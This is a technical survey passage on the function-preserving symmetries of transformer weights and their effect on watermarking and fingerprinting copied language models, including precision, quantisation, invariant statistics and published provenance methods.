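Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect in 2023, when they marked copies of the first LLaMA models stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. To mark them, they reordered the attention heads and MLP neurons, turned the rotary planes by random angles, and multiplied the RMSNorm gains by random factors between 0.1 and 10.

Each part of the model had a prepared list of 256 possible changes, so picking one stored one byte. A 7-billion-parameter model with all three kinds of change carried a 160-byte mark.

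To see whether the marks affected the model, they ran the original and the marked copy on 1,000 Wikipedia sequences of 256 tokens and compared the most likely next token at every position. To read a mark back, they applied all 256 candidates to the original weights and chose the one whose result was closest to the suspect file. A fast version used only 100 rows of each matrix, while the full version took about 20 minutes. The table shows how many bytes the fast version recovered after two kinds of damage, with the full version's results in parentheses where they reported them.

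| Change | Next tokens that differ | Bytes recovered after noise | Bytes recovered after 3-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| reordering | 0.20% | 51.4% (99.6%) | 72.0% (100%) |
| query-key rotations | 0.18% | 100% | 100% |
| gain rescaling | 0.24% | 100% | 98.1% (100%) |
| all three | 1.77% | 60.8% (99.8%) | 70.0% (99.4%) |

Setting the smallest half of the weights to zero, or fine-tuning the model for three epochs, left every byte readable. Even the lowest rate in the table is enough to identify a copy. With a 64-byte mark, 8 bytes would match by chance about once in 100 million cases.

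Fernandez and colleagues attribute the changed tokens to the 16-bit weights, but reordering changes none of the stored values and still altered 0.20% of the tokens, so rounding during the computation must account for these. Rotations do require rounding the weights again, yet their rate was no higher. All three changes together altered far more than 0.62% of the tokens, the sum of their separate rates. Fernandez and colleagues don't explain the gap, but one possible cause is that each step rounds the results of the step before.

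The errors also grow with text length. After gain rescaling, 2.5% of predictions differed at the last position of 1,024-token sequences, compared with an average of 0.24% over shorter sequences.

The test measured single predictions on existing text, but when a model generates text, one changed token can change the rest of the text. If 0.2% of predictions differ and the differences are independent, two equivalent copies that always pick the most likely token produce the same 256 tokens about 60% of the time. At 1.77%, they do so about 1% of the time. Different generated text therefore doesn't show that two models are different, so a verifier should compare logits or single predictions instead.

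The recovery rates show that a symmetry can still be detected after noise, rounding, pruning or fine-tuning. They don't measure how well a verifier could recover an unknown change, because the search only had to choose among 256 candidates. The noise test was also more of a stress test than a realistic attack. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.0, while most weights in such a model are far smaller than 0.1, so the damaged model could hardly have worked. The fine-tuning result comes from a single model.

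### Newer measurements

To test methods for recognising copied models, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reordered parts of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and ran both models in bfloat16 (*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*). Their own method records how much each layer changes the stream, using only the lengths of vectors. Reordering doesn't affect lengths, so in exact arithmetic a reordered copy would have a similarity of exactly 1 to the original. In bfloat16, rounding lowered the similarity to between 0.9968 and 0.9979.

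A method that compares the weights entry by entry did much worse. Its similarity score fell to 0.094 for Qwen and 0.043 for Llama when Tang and colleagues reordered the MLPs, the attention layers and the residual stream together. They don't report how many output tokens changed, so their results can't replace the 2023 figures.

Their mathematical argument also has a gap. It uses the attention formula without RoPE and so allows any shared reordering of the query and key coordinates, but an arbitrary one would change the output of both models they tested. The very high similarities suggest that the experiment used only reorderings that RoPE permits, such as reorderings of the values or of whole heads.

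*Same Function, Different Gradients* reports even smaller effects for scale changes. Kim moved scale factors between queries and keys, or between values and outputs, in models including GPT-2-large and the Llama-style TinyLlama. Among the text-generating models, predictions changed in only one test, on one layer of GPT-2-large, where 0.0492% of the predicted next tokens differed. Kim attributes this to finite precision.

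The earlier tests by Sweeney, in 32-bit arithmetic, and by Wang and Wang left the outputs almost unchanged. An obfuscator can get similar accuracy by storing the copy in 32 bits, but this doubles the file size.

### Badly conditioned changes

Rounding errors grow when the obfuscator picks a matrix that stretches some directions much more than others. The ratio between the largest and smallest stretch is the matrix's condition number. For example, let B have rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.0078125), which gives it a condition number of about 500, and let a column of W_V be (1, 0.5).

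1. The new column is (1.5, 1.50390625), which bfloat16 has to store as (1.5, 1.5).
2. The inverse of B has the rows (129, −128) and (−128, 128), which bfloat16 stores exactly.
3. Multiplying the stored column by this inverse gives (1.5, 0) instead of (1, 0.5).

Each stored number is within 0.3% of its exact value, but the result is useless. In general, the error can be as large as the rounding error times the condition number of B. A random 128-by-128 matrix with normally distributed entries typically has a condition number of several hundred, so a careless choice of B can visibly damage a bfloat16 copy.

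Orthogonal matrices have a condition number of 1, the smallest possible, so an obfuscator who wants an accurate copy will keep B close to orthogonal, apart from scales. Scaling alone doesn't reduce accuracy, because a floating-point number keeps the same number of digits whatever its size. But a verifier can't assume B is that close to orthogonal, since a condition number of 10 or 20 may reduce accuracy too little to matter.

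In GPT-2, a badly conditioned A amplifies rounding errors in the attention scores, just as a badly conditioned B does in the values. RoPE avoids this problem for queries and keys, because the rotations and scales it permits don't amplify rounding errors.

Rotations of the stream are also perfectly conditioned, but they can still increase rounding error. In some models, a few stream coordinates have very large values that most of the matrices reading the stream hardly use. A dense rotation spreads these values over all the coordinates, so each of those matrices relies on thousands of rounded weights to cancel them. This is a reason to compute the rotated weights in high precision and to expect larger errors from a dense rotation than from a signed permutation.

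### The constant inside the norm

Changing any of Llama's 13,338,624 free numbers leaves the mean squares in RMSNorm unchanged, so the small constant added to them matters only when the whole residual stream is rescaled.

In Llama-3.1-8B the constant is 10⁻⁵. If the stream's mean square were 10⁻³, the norm's output would be about 0.5% smaller than without the constant. Doubling every writer would raise the mean square to 4 × 10⁻³ and reduce this gap to about 0.1%, so the output would grow by about 0.4%, roughly the largest rounding error in bfloat16. With a larger mean square, the change would soon be smaller than the rounding error.

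### Quantised files

Quantised files allow much less freedom. A typical 4-bit format stores each weight as an integer from −8 to 7 times a scale factor shared by a block of neighbouring weights in the same row. A rewrite is exact only if the new matrix can also be stored in this form without rounding.

Rotations almost never meet this condition. For example, rotating the weights (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 2.12), which the format rounds to (2, 2) when the scale factor is 1. Rotating these back gives (2.83, 0), an error of 6%.

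Even reorderings and sign flips can fail on quantized weights. Moving whole rows is safe because their scale factors can move with them, but reordering the residual stream also moves the columns of every matrix that reads from it. This can put weights with different scale factors into a block that must share one. Flipping the sign of −8 gives 8, which is outside the signed 4-bit range of −8 to 7, so sign flips are only safe in formats with a symmetric range.

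Some scale changes survive, because the file can change a block's scale factor and leave the integers alone. Suppose that blocks contain 128 neighbouring weights of a row, that each row computes one output coordinate, and that the scale factors themselves are precise. Llama-3.1-8B then keeps the following free numbers:

| Change | Calculation | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| scale of each rotary plane | 32 × 8 × 64 | 16,384 |
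| up and down scales, one for every 128 neurons | 32 × 112 | 3,584 |
| gains, one for every 128 coordinates | 65 × 32 | 2,080 |
| scale of each value head | 32 × 8 | 256 |
| total | | 22,304 |

This is about 1/600 of the previous number, and no rotations remain. The scales of the rotary planes survive best, because they multiply whole rows of both W_Q and W_K.

An obfuscator who has the unquantised weights can avoid the problem by rewriting them before rounding. *QuaRot* works in this order, and Ashkboos and colleagues describe its full-precision rotation as leaving the output unchanged "assuming sufficient precision". After rounding to 4 bits, the perplexity of their 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 rose by at most 0.47 points, and the model kept 99% of its zero-shot accuracy. The same steps would give an obfuscator a working copy, but not an exact equivalent of a 4-bit original, because the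 two files would contain different rounding errors.

Someone who has only the 4-bit file must expand it to 16 bits before rewriting it. Rounding the result to 4 bits again adds a second rounding error to the first. Releasing the 16-bit version avoids the second error, but the file is about four times as large and still shows traces of the original. Once a verifier undoes the rotation, the weights in each block of 128 cluster around at most 16 evenly spaced values.

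## Which weight statistics stay the same under all of these changes?

A verifier needs statistics that it can compute from a weight file and that are the same for every equivalent copy. The raw weights change when a model is reordered. In tests by Tang and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity of the raw weights fell to 0.78 after reordering only the attention layers, 0.37 after reordering only the MLPs, and 0.04 after reordering only the residual stream. A useful statistic has to combine the weights so that these changes cancel.

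### Single matrices and products

The singular values of a head's query matrix can change under these changes. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions, and multiplying the matrix by an orthogonal matrix on either side doesn't change them. Let W̄ = WD be a reader with its norm's gains D folded in. Together, the changes that a Llama model allows turn a head's query matrix W̄_Q into AW̄_QUᵀ. The rotation U of the stream doesn't affect the singular values, but the scales in A can change them. For example, if W̄_Q is the 4-by-4 identity matrix, its singular values are all 1. Doubling the queries in the first rotary plane and halving the keys there changes them to 2, 2, 1 and 1.

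The singular values of W_V are even less useful, because the change B can be any invertible matrix and so can give W_V any nonzero singular values. In a Qwen3 head, by contrast, query-key normalisation allows only an overall scaling, swaps and sign flips, so the singular values of W̄_Q stay the same up to a common factor.

Products of matrices work better because the changes inside a head or MLP meet and cancel:

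- W_O W̄_V becomes U(W_O B⁻¹)(BW̄_V)Uᵀ = U(W_O W̄_V)Uᵀ for each head.
- W̄_QᵀR(t)W̄_K becomes U(W̄_QᵀR(t)W̄_K)Uᵀ for each head and every distance t, because A commutes with R(t).
- W_down W̄_up becomes U(W_down W̄_up)Uᵀ, because each neuron's up row takes a factor c and its down column takes 1/c.

All three are invariant up to a change of residual basis. Their singular values and eigenvalues therefore stay the same, while their entries don't.

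W_down W̄_gate has a similar form but is not preserved. It is a sum over neurons of each neuron's down column times its gate row. Rescaling a neuron's up row by c divides its down column by c and leaves its gate row unchanged, so the neuron's term is divided by c. Because c can differ between neurons, the sum can change in ways that no rotation could produce.

The table applies to a model with RMSNorm before each sublayer, RoPE, SwiGLU and separate embeddings, such as Llama-2-7B. All readers have their gains folded in. A dash means the change doesn't alter those matrices.

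| Statistic | Stream rotation U | Head changes A and B | Neuron order | Up and down scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entries of a stored matrix | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| singular values of W_Q or W_K | same | changes | – | – |
| singular values of W_V or W_O | same | changes | – | – |
| singular values of W_QᵀR(t)W_K | same | same | – | – |
| singular values of W_O W_V | same | same | – | – |
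| singular values of W_up or W_down | same | – | same | changes |
| singular values of W_down W_up | same | – | same | same |
| singular values of W_down W_gate | same | – | same | changes |
| lengths and inner products of gate rows | same | – | same, in a new order | same |
| inner products of token embeddings | same | – | – | – |

The query-key product at a single distance t doesn't capture everything the head computes. At every distance, the product is a linear combination of the same d_k matrices, two for each rotary plane. These are QᵀK and QᵀJK, where Q and K are the pairs of rows that the plane contributes to W̄_Q and W̄_K respectively, and J is a quarter turn. A verifier can compare these matrices plane by plane, so each comparison is tied to a particular rotation speed.

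The product at t = 0, W_QᵀW_K, sums QᵀK over all planes, so it doesn't show how much each plane contributes. It stays the same under any invertible A, including changes that break a RoPE model, such as exchanging two planes. A statistic based on W_QᵀW_K alone would therefore have the same value for the original head and the broken one.

In *Curvature Meets Bispectrum*, Wang and Wang (2026) look for a full equivalence test for multi-head attention instead of a single list of singular values. The bispectrum is a statistic designed to stay the same when a group acts on its input, but it takes a lot of computation. They prove that curvature gives a lower bound on the bispectrum in a linearised setting, and they use the two together to save time. The bound held in 98.9% of their tests on models with 4 to 24 heads. Their theory concerns attention, so a verifier would still have to deal with the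 MLPs and the residual stream.

### Why the gains have to come first

The table holds only for reader matrices with the LayerNorm gains folded in. If a verifier uses the stored matrices instead, a rotation can change even the products, because the stored reader matrices must compensate for the mismatch between the rotated stream and the gains.

In the two-dimensional example from the section on gains, the norm has gains (1, 2) and a reader has the row (1, 1). For a token with the embedding (3, 1), the product of the stored row and the embedding is 4. After a 45-degree rotation that keeps the gains at (1, 2), the embedding is (1.414, 2.828) and the stored row is (−0.707, 1.061), so their product is 2. With the gains folded in, the row is (1, 2) before the rotation and (−0.707, 2.121) after it, and its product with the embedding is 5 both times.

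Reorderings don't cause this problem if the gains move along with their coordinates. A test that uses only such reorderings can therefore give a perfect score to a statistic that ignores the gains.

### The rows of the gate matrix

In a SwiGLU layer, no allowed change rescales a gate row. The rows can only change order, and the stream rotation turns all of them together. If g and h are two folded gate rows, written as columns, they become Ug and Uh, and

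(Ug)ᵀ(Uh) = gᵀUᵀUh = gᵀh.

The length of every gate row and the inner product of every pair of rows are the same in any copy, up to the order of the neurons. This follows from the symmetries in the earlier sections and is not a published fingerprint.

For example, the rows (3, 4) and (1, 0) have lengths 5 and 1 and inner product 3. A quarter turn makes them (−4, 3) and (0, 1), with the same lengths and inner product. Row lengths are comparable between files only after the gains are folded into the rows. A file with gains (1, 2) would store the first row as (3, 2), which has length 3.61, while an equivalent file with gains (1, 1) would store it as (3, 4), which has length 5.

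One MLP layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons, which give 60,593,536 lengths and inner products. These determine the folded gate matrix up to a rotation, so any statistic of that matrix alone that rotations leave unchanged can be computed from them.

The whole model shares one U, so more comparisons are possible across matrices:

- Inner products between gate rows from different layers survive as well. A statistic that treats each layer separately ignores them.
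- The inner product of a gate row and a token's embedding also survives, because the embedding becomes Ue. In Llama-2-7B this gives every neuron a list of 32,000 numbers, one per token. Tokens keep their places as long as the tokenizer is the same, so two neurons match if their lists match.
- The inner products between token embeddings survive in their original order, with no matching at all. If the whole stream has also changed scale, all of them change by the same factor.

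A verifier can also use statistics of each neuron's up row and down column, as long as the factor c cancels. It cancels in their inner product and in the product of their lengths. For example, a neuron might have the gate row (3, 4), the up row (0, 2) and the down column (1, 1). Setting c = −2 changes the up row to (0, −4) and the down column to (−0.5, −0.5), but their inner product stays 2 and the product of their lengths stays about 2.83. The cosine of the angle between the gate row and the up row also stays the same, except that its sign flips when c is negative.

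Other architectures need small corrections:

- With LayerNorm, the verifier has to subtract the mean from every writer column and every folded reader row first.
- With norms on a sublayer's output, as in OLMo 2, the output gains belong in the writer matrices, and the products are comparable only up to a scale for each sublayer.
- In ReGLU, a gate row can take any positive factor. Its length is no longer a property of the model, but the angles between gate rows are. W_down W_up also fails there, because the down column has to cancel the gate's factor.
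- In an ungated GELU layer, the incoming rows play the part of the gate rows.

### Fingerprints built from products

HuRef (Zeng et al., 2024) fingerprints a model by multiplying products of its weight matrices by token embeddings on both sides. For queries and keys, it computes EᵀW_QᵀW_KE, where E holds the embeddings of selected tokens. When a rotation U changes E to UE, the rotation cancels in this product, which leaves a matrix with one row and one column per token. This preserves more evidence than singular values because a verifier can compare two models' matrices entry by entry.

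Tang and colleagues tested HuRef with 4,096 rare tokens and the last two layers. Its similarity was 1.0000 in all eight tests, which reordered the MLPs, the attention layers, the residual stream or all three in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These tests covered only part of either model's symmetry group, leaving out dense rotations, scales and mixing of value coordinates. Reordering also moves weights without rounding them, so the tests don't show how rounding after a denser change would affect the fingerprint.

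HuRef has the gain problem if it uses the stored matrices. In the example above, if queries and keys both have the row (1, 1), the token's entry with itself is 4 × 4 = 16 before the rotation and 2 × 2 = 4 after it. With folded gains it is 25 in both files, so folding restores the invariance with no other change to the method. For the feed-forward part, the product must also contain W_up rather than W_gate.

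*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports other transformations that preserve the output but evade HuRef's tests. HuRef could also be used to make false accusations. Its result depends on which tokens the accuser picks, and *SELF* warns that someone could choose tokens that make two unrelated models look alike.

GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer*, needs no input tokens. It takes the singular values of W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V in each layer, keeps the largest ones, rescales them to the range from 0 to 1 and compares the lists. When the models have different numbers of layers, an alignment step looks for the best match between layers. *Ghost in the Transformer* tests the method on one scaled and one permuted copy of Llama-2-7B. GhostSpec gave both a score of 0.9761, the highest it gave any pair, while cosine similarity between the raw weights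 was 0.597 and 0.386.

Algebraically, the products are unchanged by every A and B that a Llama model allows, and by every U if the gains are first multiplied into the matrices. However, the published formula multiplies the stored matrices without the gains, and neither test copy was made with a dense rotation, so the test supports a weaker claim than the algebra.

*SELF* uses only queries and keys. Its theorems cover a reordering of the stream combined with any invertible change to the queries and the matching inverse change to the keys. It keeps the largest singular values of W_QᵀW_K and the eigenvalues of W_QW_Kᵀ. (The paper writes vectors as rows, so its formulas have the transposes the other way round.)

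The two lists in *SELF* are essentially the singular values and the eigenvalues of one matrix, W_QᵀW_K, because XY and YX have the same nonzero eigenvalues for any two matrices X and Y. Both lists stay the same under any rotation of the stream, not only the reorderings in the theorems, again provided the gains are folded.

The attention formula in *SELF* has no rotary matrix, so the fingerprint uses only distance 0. This doesn't make it miss a true copy, but it does discard some of the evidence in a RoPE model. *SELF* also leaves out the MLPs, including their gate rows, on the grounds that MLP structure varies between models.

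In both methods, a layer's product is the sum over its heads. With shared keys, the key matrix has fewer rows than the query matrix, so a verifier has to repeat each shared key block once for each query head that uses it before multiplying. With query-key normalisation, each head's W_Q and W_K can change scale separately, which changes the sum. Comparing the heads individually, up to scale, avoids this scaling problem.

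### A fingerprint from the shape of the spectrum

*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Prasad et al., 2026) reduces each weight matrix W to one number. This number is a fitted exponent that describes how quickly the largest half of the eigenvalues of WᵀW (the squared singular values of W) falls off. If λ₀ is the largest eigenvalue outside that half and k eigenvalues lie above it, the exponent is 1 + k/Σ ln(λ/λ₀), where the sum runs over those k eigenvalues. A model's signature lists the exponents for seven kinds of matrix in every layer, and the paper compares models by how these exponents rise and fall with depth.

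The exponent depends only on ratios of eigenvalues, so multiplying the whole matrix by a constant or by orthogonal matrices doesn't change it. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues rescaled matching query and key matrices, and matching value and output matrices, by constant factors, and they reordered MLP neurons. Their similarity measure stayed near 1, while raw cosine similarity fell to about 0 after the reordering.

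Those tests again covered only part of the group. Suppose a value matrix has four perpendicular rows with squared lengths 1, 2, 4 and 8. Then k = 2 and λ₀ = 2, and the exponent is 1 + 2/(ln 4 + ln 2) = 1.96. Multiplying the whole matrix by 10 leaves the exponent unchanged. Doubling only the last row, which is one choice of B, raises that row's squared length from 8 to 32 and lowers the exponent to 1.58.

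Of the seven matrices, only W_gate has an exponent that stays the same under the whole Llama group, and only when the gains are folded into the weights. The plane scales in A change the exponents of W_Q and W_K, B changes those of W_V and W_O, and the neurons' scales change those of W_up and W_down.

### Recovering the change instead of cancelling it

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, estimates U instead of using a statistic that U doesn't change. Their analysis of the orthogonal changes that a model with grouped queries and RMSNorm permits also gives a single U for the whole residual stream, so MDIR starts with the embeddings. If the tokenizers differ, it uses the tokens that the two models share.

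It works in three steps:

1. Find the orthogonal matrix Ũ that best maps one embedding matrix onto the other.
2. Find the reordering P closest to Ũ, by maximising the trace of PŨᵀ.
3. Turn the trace into a p-value, d! · exp(−trace²/2), an estimate of how likely such a close match would be for a random rotation. The factor d! allows for having searched through all reorderings.

For an exact copy with 4,096 coordinates, reordered or not, the trace is 4,096 and the formula gives roughly 10^(−3,630,000). Zhang and Goldstein tested MDIR on LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models. It classified every pair correctly, while HuRef was 99.2% accurate.

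The perfect score shows that MDIR recognises ordinary descendants, but it provides little evidence about symmetries. Zhang and Goldstein note that the changes inside the heads are trivial in every LeaFBench model. The p-value measures closeness to a reordering, so it isn't significant for a dense rotation, even one that maps the embeddings onto each other perfectly. For such a rotation, the misfit in step 1 is better evidence. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their current numerical methods might miss some combinations of changes.

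### Matching neurons by their activations

Zhu and colleagues test whether two models started from independent random weights. Their simplest test pairs each neuron of one model with the most similar neuron in the other and checks whether their positions agree. Fine-tuning leaves neurons in place, but training treats a layer's neurons interchangeably, so similar neurons in independently trained models share a position only by chance. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models with the Llama-7B architecture. Zhu and colleagues point out that reordering the neurons defeats it.

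They therefore built a test that runs both models on the same text, matches the neurons once by their gate inputs and once by their up values, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Reordering the neurons of one model changes both matchings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. They conjecture that gate and up rows can't be reordered separately, and the derivation for SwiGLU layers in the section on MLPs confirms this for generic weights.

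This test covers more of the group than the others. The MLP computes gate inputs and up values after the norm, so rotating the stream, changing the gains or changing the insides of the heads doesn't affect them. Multiplying an up row by a positive factor doesn't change the cosine similarity, but a negative factor reverses its sign, so the test covers the whole group only if it compares absolute values.

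Zhu and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which is derived from Llama-2-7B, one at a time with layers twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the originals. Their test still detected the relationship between the two models for all 32 layers. They didn't try every symmetry, and they concede that nobody can list all the changes that preserve a model's output.

The test has no guaranteed error rate, so it was checked on 141 independent pairs of unrelated models. Its outputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. For two OLMo models trained on the same data from different random weights, the outputs at four points in training were 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The last is somewhat low, but at least one of four independent draws would be that low about 10% of the time.

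### Surviving the symmetries isn't enough

A statistic can be the same for all equivalent copies of a model and still fail to distinguish related models from independently trained ones. A model's output probabilities are the extreme case, since by definition no exact symmetry changes them. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of CodeLlama-7B differed more from those of its parent, Llama-2-7B, than the outputs of two independently trained models differed from each other.

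Comparing activations has a similar problem. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the hidden states of two models on the same inputs with a similarity measure called CKA, and proves that CKA doesn't change under reorderings or an overall scaling. Linear CKA depends only on inner products between hidden states, so no rotation changes it either. *REEF* reports an average similarity of 0.96 for relatives of Llama-2-7B and 0.24 for unrelated models.

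Tang and colleagues couldn't reproduce that gap on seven newer model families, where unrelated pairs averaged 0.72 and all scored above 0.5. The high scores are partly a statistical artefact of using few inputs. With 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, even random vectors scored 0.976, and a corrected formula reduced that to 0.001. But unrelated trained models still averaged 0.69 after the correction, probably because models trained on similar text learn similar representations.

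Weight-based statistics can fail in the same way. In the comparison by Zhang, Prasad and colleagues, GhostSpec gave Llama-2-7B a higher similarity to the first LLaMA (0.94), which was trained independently, than to a Chinese fine-tune of Llama-2-7B itself (0.80). Their own signature also gave Llama-2-7B a higher similarity to the first LLaMA (0.92) than to a copy of Llama-2-7B with 30% of its weights removed (0.89).

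HuRef separates unrelated models much better but fails to recognise heavily trained descendants. In Tang and colleagues' tests, unrelated pairs averaged 0.003. CodeLlama-7B and Llemma-7B, which were trained on hundreds of billions more tokens, scored only 0.018 and 0.016 against Llama-2-7B, although the cosine similarity of their raw weights was still above 0.5. Zhu and colleagues' matching test gave Llemma and every other relative a value no larger than 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, which suggests that individual neurons remain recognisable after long training. None of these papers measures how far the inner products between gate rows drift during that training.
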